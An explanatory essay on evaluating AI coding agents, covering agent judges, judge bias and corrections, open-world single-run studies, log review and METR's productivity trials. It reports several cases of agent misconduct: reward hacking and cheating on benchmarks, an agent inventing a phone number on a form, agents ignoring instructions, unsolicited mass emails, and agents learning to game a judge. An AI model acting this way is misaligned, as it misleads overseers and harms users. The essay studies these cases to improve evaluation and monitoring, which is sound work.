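A judge that sees only a diff or a report can't tell whether the product works. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao et al., 2024) proposes giving the judge its own tools. The judge maps the project's files and how they depend on each other, then finds and reads those relevant to a requirement, including images and documents. If it has a log of the developer agent's actions, it extracts the relevant passages. Then it decides whether the work meets the requirement.

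The test used 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three open-source coding agents had attempted the tasks using GPT-4o. Three experts graded the results separately and then argued until they agreed. This took them 86.5 hours in total, while the judge took about two hours and cost $31. The table compares each grader's verdicts with the experts' consensus. Neither model judge had the action logs. The "reject everything" column is calculated from the share of requirements that the experts said each agent had met.

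| Agent that did the work | Reject everything | Model judge without tools | Agent judge | Average single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 77.9% | 84.2% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-Pilot | 55.2% | 65.3% | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 60.4% | 90.4% | 85.7% |

The judge without tools scored 60.4%, hardly better than it would have scored by rejecting every requirement. It passed 11.5% of OpenHands' requirements, and the experts passed 42.9%. Together, these figures imply that it recognised only about one in six of the requirements OpenHands had met, while the agent judge recognised nearly nine in ten.

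Much of the gain came from finding the right file. The researchers also gave the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but this made it less accurate because one mistake led to others. An evaluator should therefore grade each item without referring to its verdicts on the others.

These were small projects of a few hundred lines, so the results may not carry over to a 200,000-line service. The judge also has no module that runs the finished program. Later graders can run some code. The automated grader for GDPval works in a container that can run only Python, so Patwardhan and colleagues had to exclude three software tasks. FrontierCode 2.0, a newer version of Cognition's benchmark, runs hidden tests and uses a model judge for the rest of its rubric. It also scans the agent's log for signs that the agent looked up the solution.

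At the gym company, a judge of this kind would start a test copy of the service, log in as an invented member and book the last place in a class. It would then try to book the same class as a second member, save the response and check it against the requirement. A program would restore the original data before the next item. The judge shouldn't be able to edit the code, and it should save its commands so an engineer can repeat any surprising result.

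### How often judges agree with experts

In GDPval, which covers varied professional work, agreement averaged 65.7% between the automated grader and human experts, and 70.8% between the experts themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts' scores, so a tie and a win count as half agreement.

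The grader looks nearly as good as an expert on this measure, but as with code reviewers, some of the agreement is due to chance. Two graders flipping coins would agree 50% of the time, so the experts are about 21 points above chance and the grader about 16. Chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins, and agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't treat the grader as a full substitute.

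The 65.7% figure also doesn't apply to GDPval-AA, which uses different judges and compares models with each other. Ranking two strong models' reports is probably harder than ranking a weak model's report against a professional's.

Model judges vary widely in accuracy, even on questions with known answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a benchmark on which their accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%. METR found that maintainers accepted only 68% of previously merged human work, which suggests that no single reviewer's verdict on code should be treated as the truth. A judge's grades for the gym's pull requests should be compared with those of two engineers who have graded the same changes independently.

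### What sways a model judge

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists length and style among the features that may influence a judge. A longer report also has more chances to satisfy a rubric item, and Artificial Analysis uses length-adjusted scores for two medical benchmarks. The gym engineer can measure the effect by padding the descriptions of 20 pull requests without adding information, then grading both versions. If the padded versions pass more often, the judge is biased toward longer descriptions.

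A judge may also favour work by models from its own family. The GDPval grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less when grading work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. But Artificial Analysis checked the three models it uses to judge legal work for the same bias and found very little. The size of the bias evidently depends on the judge and the task, so the engineer should use a judge from a different company than the agent's and still check it against people.

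Confident claims are a problem when the judge can't check them. In one of the business benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs, the rubric judge never receives the source files that a report cites. It is told to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail an item merely because it can't open the source. This avoids penalizing honest work, but an invented citation with a plausible page number could also pass. The same problem arises when an agent writes "tested against last month's bookings" in a pull request. The engineer can remove such claims before grading or give the judge the test log.

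Some faults are hard for a judge to notice because it lacks the knowledge needed to avoid them. A model that would have deleted the year-end accounts routine because it didn't know about the job that calls it will probably approve the deletion. There is less direct evidence for this, but Fiedler found a related failure in judges marking answers to exam questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, were especially bad at rejecting wrong biology answers from a smaller model, Gemma 3. A preference for models from the same family can't fully explain this, because Mistral Large did even worse than Gemma 4 31B. The results don't show whether the judges would have made the same mistakes themselves.

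Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each pass 30% of bad work and their errors are independent, a majority will pass about 22% of it. If they all miss the same faults, a majority will still pass 30%.

### Correcting the score

If the evaluator knows how often a judge errs, she can correct its overall score. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good changes, rejects 70% of bad ones, and passes 60% of the gym's 400 pull requests. Writing *θ* for the true share of good changes, the passes consist of 90% of the good changes and 30% of the bad ones:

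0.60 = 0.90*θ* + 0.30(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%

The judge passed 180 of 200 good changes and 60 of 200 bad ones. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The allowance for maintainers who accept some bad work had the same form.

Lee and colleagues show that a judge with these error rates scores an agent too high when less than 75% of its work is good, and too low when more than 75% is good. The judge also makes differences look smaller. If an agent improves from 40% good work to 60%, the judge's score rises only from 54% to 66%.

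The correction requires people to grade some of the work, possibly a lot of it. Suppose the gym's reviewers accept 30 of the 60 randomly chosen changes, and the judge passes 27 of those 30 and rejects 21 of the other 30. These error rates are the same as above, but each is now estimated from only 30 changes. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval for the true share of about 30% to 69%. The reviewers' verdicts on the 60 changes alone give a narrower interval, roughly 38% to 62%.

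So with this judge, correcting the score gives a less precise answer than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition which implies that a judge with equal error rates on good and bad work must be right more than 85% of the time before this correction can give a more precise answer than counting the human verdicts alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier benchmark.

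Another method makes better use of the same data by starting from the reviewers' 50% and adjusting it for any difference between the judge's pass rates on the sample and on the whole set. The judge passed 60% of the sample. If it had passed 64% of all 400 changes, the sample would look slightly worse than the rest, and the estimate should rise. The best weight for that 4-point difference is about *θ*(1 − *θ*)*J* / [*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the judge's pass rate and *J* is the sum of its two accuracy rates minus 1. The weight here is 0.25 × 0.60 / 0.24, or 0.625, so the estimate would rise by 2.5 points to 52.5%. The margin of error is about a fifth smaller than with the reviewers alone. If the judge is no better than chance, *J* is zero and the estimate stays at 50%.

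### Error rates from the wrong work

The correction can mislead if the judge's error rates were measured on work that differs from the agent's. Suppose the judge rejects 70% of bad changes in last year's pull requests but only 40% of the agent's bad changes, because the agent's look tidier. The same 60% pass rate would then imply a true rate of (0.60 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.40 − 1), which is zero, but an engineer using last year's error rates would report 50%.

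Fiedler observed an error of this sort when comparing Gemma 3 with Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the Mistral judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better. The sample-based method correctly ranked Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

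Lee and colleagues favour the 1978 correction because it remains valid when the share of good work changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. The sample-based method gives a wrong estimate if the hand-graded work is better or worse on average than the rest. This is a reason to draw the hand-graded changes at random from the agent's 400, as the gym company's engineer has done. If she also wants a figure for payment code alone, she needs enough hand-graded payment changes to check the judge on them.

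### When agents train against the judge

An agent can exploit a judge's errors even without training. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good attempts and rejects 70% of bad ones. Half of the agent's attempts are good, and it keeps trying until one passes. Each attempt has a 45% chance of being good and passing and a 15% chance of being bad and passing, so only 75% of its submissions are good, even though all of them pass. The correction formula would give an impossible 117%. On a harder task where only 10% of attempts are good, 25% of submissions would be good, and the judge's score would still be 100%.

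The work did improve in both cases, so using a judge to select among attempts can be worthwhile. Patwardhan and colleagues had a GPT-5 judge pick the best of four attempts, but they also made other changes, including a new prompt. The rate at which experts preferred the agent's work rose by 5 points. The researchers credit the prompt for this, so it's unclear how much the selection added.

Training creates a bigger problem, because the agent can learn to produce the kinds of bad work that the judge accepts. If descriptions that mention "comprehensive testing" pass more often, training will reward the phrase whether or not the agent ran any tests. The share of bad work that the judge rejects may then fall far below 70%, while the agent's score keeps rising. Zhuge and colleagues hoped that agents and judges would improve each other through repeated feedback, but their experiment didn't test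 this.

A developer who trains an agent with a model judge should keep a second judge out of training and have people grade a fresh random sample of the agent's work after each round. If the training judge's score rises from 60% to 90% while the reviewers still accept about half of the work, the agent has mostly learned to get higher scores from that judge. The held-out judge may reveal the problem earlier, but it could share the training judge's blind spots, so it can't replace human review.

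## Judging a single long run from its product and logs

Reviewers and model judges grade the weekend's work one pull request at a time. The engineer can't learn from their grades how the refund rule got lost, or why the agent kept going to 400 changes when her cap was 60. To find out, she has to treat the weekend as a single run, use the finished service herself, and read the agent's logs. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of study an open-world evaluation.

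They describe it by five criteria. The agent works in a real setting, with live users or services, instead of a sealed test environment. The task would take a person days or weeks. The evaluation uses only one or a few tasks, so people can examine each closely. People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. The verdict rests mainly on a close reading of the agent's logs rather than on a single averaged score.

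No single criterion decides whether an evaluation is open-world. Kapoor and colleagues count Anthropic's C compiler as an open-world evaluation although the agents worked in a sealed environment. OpenAI's GDPval resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade it by hand, and an ordinary benchmark when Artificial Analysis has models grade it. The gym company's weekend run is long, consists of one task and allows some human help, but the agent works on a copy with no live customers. The run meets the last criterion only if somebody reads the logs.

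### Before, during and after the run

The engineer's Friday plan already covers her three claims, the budget, the rules about help and a rehearsal. She should add a sentence saying what a good result would show. For example, it might show that this agent *can* find and make useful changes to this service in a weekend, but not that it usually will.

During the run, the evaluator logs every command and its output, every file change, every message and the cost of each step, and keeps the log where the agent can't edit it. Each time a person has contact with the agent, the evaluator should also note what the person did and whether a better agent would have needed the help.

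A person or another program also has to watch the agent while it works. In AI Village, several agents with their own computers pursue public goals such as raising money for charity. Agents there tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a second agent that flags odd actions as they happen. A flag may come too late if the emails have already gone out, so a stricter monitor checks each action beforehand and can block it. METR's *Notes* describes a basic monitor of this kind, the claims that would have to be true for it to work, and the gaps in the evidence for those claims.

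Whoever tries out the merged service as a customer on Monday shouldn't read the agent's report first, because it could steer her towards the parts that work.

### An app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues run CRUX, a project that regularly conducts such studies. In the first study, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because they wanted to test the work other than coding, such as handling signing certificates, a published privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50.

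The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later, and nearly all of the run's $1,000 cost came from checking for Apple's decision.

People stepped in five times, once because the harness crashed, but only one intervention was the agent's fault. The agent had lost track of login details the team had given it earlier, and a team member suggested using them again. The agent looked for them but didn't try to sign in. It found a stored key that let it carry on.

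The agent made a second error, which nobody noticed until the team reviewed the logs. When filling in Apple's form, it made up a phone number, using one reserved for fiction. The agent's score doesn't include this error because it counts the times people helped, and here the agent should have asked for help but didn't. Counting only interventions gives a better score to an agent that invents an answer than to one that asks for it. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that telling the agent it would be judged on unnecessary help may have encouraged this. They defend telling it by arguing that an agent that completes a task has shown that it can, whether or not it knows about the test. That argument is reasonable for judging whether the app got published, but less so for judging how the agent behaved along the way.

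The logs also showed that, partway through the wait, the agent handed the status checks to smaller helper agents and shortened its notes without being told to. These changes cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

Apple approved the app, but trying it revealed faults. A sound switch does nothing, and a screenshot in the store listing has visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the study couldn't test how the agent would have answered them. The result was still close enough to full automation that the team warned Apple four weeks before publishing, since a spammer could use the same setup to submit thousands of apps.

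### A compiler, a browser and a port

Larger projects have drawn much more outside scrutiny. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how agents wrote a compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had agents write a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, to another programming language.

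| Project | Goal | Scale and cost | Existing tests or reference program | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, February 2026 | Write a compiler from scratch that can build the Linux kernel | 16 agents, nearly 2,000 sessions, 100,000 lines, $20,000 | Standard test suites and GCC, a long-established compiler | Failed on "hello world" as delivered, but an expert was generally impressed by the code |
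| Browser, January 2026 | Write a web browser from scratch | Hundreds of agents for a week, over a million lines | Other browsers, for how a page should look | Welcome page hung when built with the standard script |
| Bun port, reported July 2026 | Move Bun from the language Zig to Rust | Much of it by a pre-release Claude Fable 5 | Bun's test suite and the Zig version | The Rust version is already running inside Claude Code |

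Carlini put much of his effort into the checks. *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* quotes him as writing that the program verifying the task must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. GCC helps here because it shows what the right result is and makes faults easier to locate. If a large program fails when a few of its files are compiled with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, the fault is probably in those few files.

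According to a summary of *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the resulting compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor, as well as the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis. Yet Kapoor and colleagues found users complaining that, as delivered, it couldn't compile "hello world", the one-line program that beginners write first. These reports can both be true, because building the kernel is a far harder test of the compiler's logic but doesn't necessarily show what happens when someone else installs it on their own machine.

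Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *22nd February 2026*. So two competent outsiders could reach opposite verdicts on the same compiler, depending on whether they were judging what agents can now write or what somebody can use. The problem is greater for the browser, which could display simple websites, a remarkable result for a week's unattended work, but was far from ready for a company to release.

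Sumner's account of the Bun port comes from an interested party. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Willison (2026), in *8th July 2026*, says the process included trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers try to break the work. Eleven days later, Willison found the names of 563 source files from the Rust version inside the Claude Code program. He concluded that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices, although Bun had not yet put it into a regular release.

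His check shows that Anthropic trusted the port enough to ship it, but not whether the port was worth making. Sumner wanted the port because he was tired of worrying about crashes, so the best evidence would be each version's crashes per thousand hours of use, counted over several months.

### Why a port is easier to judge

Suppose the gym company had asked for a port of its booking service to another programming language instead of an improved version. The engineer could replay 100,000 recorded requests on both versions and compare the answers. If 99,940 match, she has 60 differences to investigate, and each is a fault in the port unless the old version was wrong. She doesn't have to decide what a good booking service would do, because the old version supplies the expected answers.

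If the agent's job was to improve the service, a difference may be an intended improvement. Of the same 60 differences, 25 might be double bookings that the new version correctly refuses, 20 might be refunds that it wrongly refuses, and 15 might be search results in a new order that some members like and others don't, so somebody has to judge every one. The hundreds of changes that only rename or reorganise code will produce no differences, so the replay can't show whether they did any good.

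This makes ports easy to evaluate and also well suited to agents, which can compare their output with the old program's as often as they like. According to a summary of *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the port was mechanical and driven by the test suite, and Claude's help made it realistic without pausing work on new features for a year. Lattner also sees manual rewriting and translation becoming natural work for AI. Success at a port is therefore weak evidence that the same agent can decide what a codebase needs.

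Comparing an agent's program with a reference program also tests only the inputs that somebody tries. In February 2026, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare spent $1,100 using Claude to reimplement Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, and advertised that the result covered 94% of the original. According to Kapoor and colleagues, later analyses found persistent security weaknesses. Ordinary use can miss such weaknesses because it exercises the features people want, while attackers look for requests that no ordinary user would send. Kapoor and colleagues add that the project relied on tests and tools that people had built over years, which few other projects have.

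### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a later CRUX study, tested agents on work with no reference program. Two groups of researchers each supplied the central question of a paper they had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent tried to answer the question, and researchers from the group that supplied it graded what the agent wrote on the conference's six-point scale. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

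The two questions were how far the personas of language models can be controlled, and how to detect that the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, further credits for experiments, and open access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Africa, who graded the persona paper, called the experiments "bizarre" and suspected that the agent had made choices after seeing the results. Nguyen, who graded the other, objected that the agent had tried a few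 signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

The graders thought the agents' opening ideas were sensible and much like their own early ones. According to the logs, the persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five and dropped its other ideas. The other agent gave up each of its ideas after small experiments, mostly on artificial data, and decided to write a paper reporting failure. Earlier trial runs had ended the same way, so Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to explore for longer. The agents acknowledged this instruction and then ignored it. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have got them rejected.

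The agents handled criticism badly. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft without seeing how it was made, and in about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised most of the complaints that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared itself done seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection.

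People stepped in three times: to patch the harness, to give the agents an extra day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. The last two helped the agents, so ungenerous treatment doesn't explain the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the two runs with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol's one improvement was finding a real dataset to work with, and it otherwise failed in much the same way. It also spent all its money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

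There are reasons to discount the result. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approach to the question. The design also required a paper, so an agent couldn't simply report that it had made no progress. Members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they chose the questions and interpreted the logs. The model's own reviews raised the same complaints as the graders, which suggests that the graders weren't merely defending their own approach. But this agreement is weak evidence because the model never accepted a paper, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdict both times.

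Each of the agents' experiments ran properly, and a reviewer checking them one by one would have found little wrong with most. The agents' mistake was settling early on a poor direction. The gym company's agent, told to "improve this codebase", can do the same, for example by deciding in the first hour that improvement means tidier names and then renaming things for the next 60 hours. The engineer should therefore check the log for when the agent settled on what to improve, what else it considered, and whether it ever changed its mind.

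### How much one run can support

A single run is a sample of one, and Kapoor and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They argue that one success is enough for their purpose, which is to learn what an agent can do at best, because what is barely possible now may soon be common. That defence is sound, but one success shows little beyond feasibility. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only success rates below 5%, because an agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 5% chance of succeeding on the first. Where repeated runs are affordable, Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting the success rate over those runs or per dollar.

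One success proves that an agent can do something, whereas one failure may only mean that this attempt went badly. Two rejections out of two, taken alone, are compatible with an agent whose papers are accepted up to 78% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues instead base their case on the reviews and logs, which show that neither paper came close to acceptance and that the same mistakes recurred with a different model and harness. This is much better evidence than the count, though it still comes from two questions.

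Single runs also can't rank agents, because the same agent may vary more from run to run than two agents differ from each other. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and leave ranking to benchmarks. The gym company could compare two agents by giving each five weekend runs, all starting from Friday's version. At $2,000 and 46 hours of review per run, the ten runs would take $20,000 and 460 hours, which is more than most firms would spend on choosing a tool.

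Evaluators may also count people's help as the agent's work. In a project that Dimitris Papailiopoulos led in March 2026, two agents had to train a model to behave like a general-purpose computer. Both failed and resorted to reward hacking when left alone, but one succeeded when a person guided it. Kapoor and colleagues reply that banning help would be worse, since an agent would then fail at a CAPTCHA and the evaluator would learn nothing about its real abilities. They ask evaluators to record when, why and how people stepped in. Interpreting that record still takes judgment, as they admit about their own decision to blame the harness for the crash, but readers who disagree can use it to reassess the run.

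### Reading the logs

The log of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Reading 100 million tokens would take a person 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, at about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. So evaluators have models read the logs and people check what the models flag. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, point out that these tools aren't foolproof and need evaluation themselves. They also note that the leading AI companies now release only summaries of their models' reasoning. A log may therefore record everything the agent did but only part of its reasoning.

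The engineer can estimate how many incidents her models miss by having two of them read the log separately. Suppose one model finds 20 incidents in the weekend's log, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second model found 10 of the first model's 20, so if they search independently, it probably found about half of all the incidents, which puts the total near 30. Together they found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. If both models overlook the same kinds of incident, the true total is higher.

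Logs can show that a run's score is too high or too low. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks and used a model to help inspect those from four. Some agents had found the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, which made their scores too high. One harness had leaked data to the agent, so the researchers had to throw out its results. On one benchmark, agents were instructed not to guess, and some models withheld answers even though they had found the right information, which made their scores too low. The logs also showed that agents had charged the wrong credit card in tests of flight booking.

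An evaluator who finds cheating still has to decide how to count it, and that decision can affect the result more than anything else in the study. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR used the same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

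The way an evaluator counts cheated runs can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It solves six honestly, passes eight by cheating and fails six. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeded on 6 of 20 tasks, or 30%, and its time horizon is shorter than 50 hours. If the evaluator drops the cheated runs, it succeeded on 6 of the remaining 12, or 50%, and its horizon is exactly 50 hours. If every pass counts, it succeeded on 14 of 20, or 70%, and its horizon is longer than 50 hours.

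The right count depends on the question. A company that wants to know how often it will get usable work should count cheating as failure. This count may understate what the model could do without cheating, since it might have solved some of those eight tasks honestly. Dropping the cheated runs assumes that the model would have solved those tasks as often as the others, which is probably too generous because a model has more reason to cheat when a task is hard. Counting every pass mostly measures how well the model gets past the grader. When the three results differ as much as METR's, an evaluator should report all of them and treat none as a precise measure of ability.

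Publishing the logs lets other people redo the first readers' counts and find what they missed. Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs of their app study for this reason. Kirgis and colleagues could release logs for only one of their two questions, because the other group's paper was still unpublished. The gym company can't publish a log that might contain members' addresses or the details of an unfixed security flaw. It can still let an outside engineer search the whole log on the company's own machines and report what she finds to someone other than the person who launched the agent.

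## Randomised trials of whether agents save time

Logs can show how long the gym company's engineer spent instructing the agent and checking its work, but not how long her team would have taken without the agent. A randomised trial estimates that missing figure by assigning each person's tasks at random to be done with or without AI.

METR has run two such trials with experienced open-source programmers. In early 2025, AI made them slower, although they thought it had made them faster. In late 2025 it probably made them faster, but some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR doesn't trust its own estimate.

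### How chance makes the comparison fair

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked each developer to list real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, from a project they already worked on. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Otherwise they had to work without generative AI, though they could still use search engines. They did the tasks in any order, submitted each as a pull request, made the changes reviewers asked for, and reported the time they had spent.

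Without the coin flip, developers might give the easy tasks to AI and keep the hard ones, which would make AI look fast. The coin flip removes that bias on average. Differences between developers also matter less, because each one works in both groups.

Listing the tasks first also prevents a problem with trials that count output. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), three field experiments with 4,867 developers found that AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Becker and colleagues object that such counts can rise without anyone getting more done. For example, if developers with AI submit the same work as 13 pull requests instead of 10, the count goes up by 30%.

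A coin flip can still produce uneven groups. In the early trial, the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and a plain comparison of average times made AI look 34% slower. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *δ* × log *F* + error

*T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, and *AI* is 1 for tasks in the AI group and 0 for the others. The proportional change in time is *e*^*β* − 1, so a *β* of 0.174 means tasks took 19% longer with AI. The forecasts can't bias the result because developers made them before the coin flip.

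Even when tasks are randomised, developers know which group each task is in, so they might work harder on the tasks without AI to outdo the AI. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) points out that such an effect should fade as the novelty wears off, but the data showed no fading. Randomisation also doesn't ensure that the work is of equal quality in both groups. Above all, it provides no evidence about people who never joined the trial or tasks that nobody submitted.

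### The early-2025 trial

Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been trivial. But it held up well when Becker and colleagues tested other explanations. Developers left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by developers' reports. The recordings showed forbidden AI use in only three of 54 tasks.

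Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a cut of 39%, and machine-learning specialists 38%.

If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it, a developer who thinks AI saved 20% must believe the task would otherwise have taken 149 minutes. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though they could predict fairly well which tasks would be long. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6.

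Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that Nate Rush, who co-led the study, says it doesn't fully explain this gap between felt and measured speed. The recordings suggest that developers may have mistaken easier work for faster work. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, reading the model's output, waiting and doing nothing visible. Some said the work felt like less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

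So an engineer's impression that an agent saved her a day is weak evidence that it did. Reports of much larger gains are now common. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated gains of up to 12 times in informal polls in October 2026, and that METR called these estimates very weak evidence.

The slowdown has several plausible causes. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and all the developers reported having to modify AI code. They also knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues therefore don't claim that AI slowed most programmers, even in early 2025, and they think it may have helped people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

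Lack of practice is a less certain explanation. One developer had used Cursor for more than 50 hours and was about 25% faster with AI, which might suggest that the others needed more experience. After the paper appeared online, a second developer admitted that they had misreported their experience and had actually used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and including their tasks moved the estimated effect for experienced users to about zero.

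### The late-2025 trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they provided data on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results and their reasons for distrusting them in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. In the table, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

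| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

METR's post reports the result for returning developers as a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes their result as essentially unchanged since the first trial, apparently because it misreads the figure as another slowdown.

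Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The change between the trials is somewhat better evidence. If the trials were independent and AI's effect had stayed the same, a swing at least as large as the one from +19% to −18% would occur about 2% of the time. But the ten returning developers may not be typical of the original 16, and the tasks may have changed.

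The result for new developers is surprising, because some of their projects were smaller and less mature, and Becker and colleagues had thought AI might help more on such projects. The difference between −4% and −18% could easily be due to chance, or it could come from who took part and which tasks they submitted.

### What the trial missed

A selection effect is a bias that arises when the people or tasks measured differ from those left out. METR (2026) found selection effects among both developers and tasks. A growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, so the trial lacked some of the people who expected the most from AI. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

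METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the trial can't separate the two effects.

Withheld tasks can hide a large saving. Suppose the gym company's engineers have tasks that would take 100 hours without AI. AI makes no difference to 70 hours of this work and speeds up the other 30 hours fivefold. The total with AI is 70 + 30/5 = 76 hours, a saving of 24%. If the engineers withhold all the work that AI speeds up, the trial covers only the 70 hours that AI doesn't change and finds no saving. If they withhold half of that work, the trial covers 85 hours of work that takes 73 with AI, so it finds a saving of 14%.

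The coin flip can be fair in all three cases. The trial gives the right answer for the tasks that entered it, but the company wanted to answer a different question.

A record of the withheld tasks would at least limit the error. If those tasks amount to 30 of the 100 hours and the trial finds no effect on the other 70, the total saving can be at most 30%, and only if AI does the withheld work instantly. The saving can't be negative unless AI slows the withheld work down.

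METR's regression averages the proportional change in time for each task instead of adding up hours, so it wouldn't give 24% even if engineers submitted every task. If all the tasks are equally long and 30% of them take a fifth of the time, the average change is a factor of 0.2^0.3, or 0.62, which is a saving of 38%. Someone who wants to know how many hours a team will save should therefore also ask for the change in total hours.

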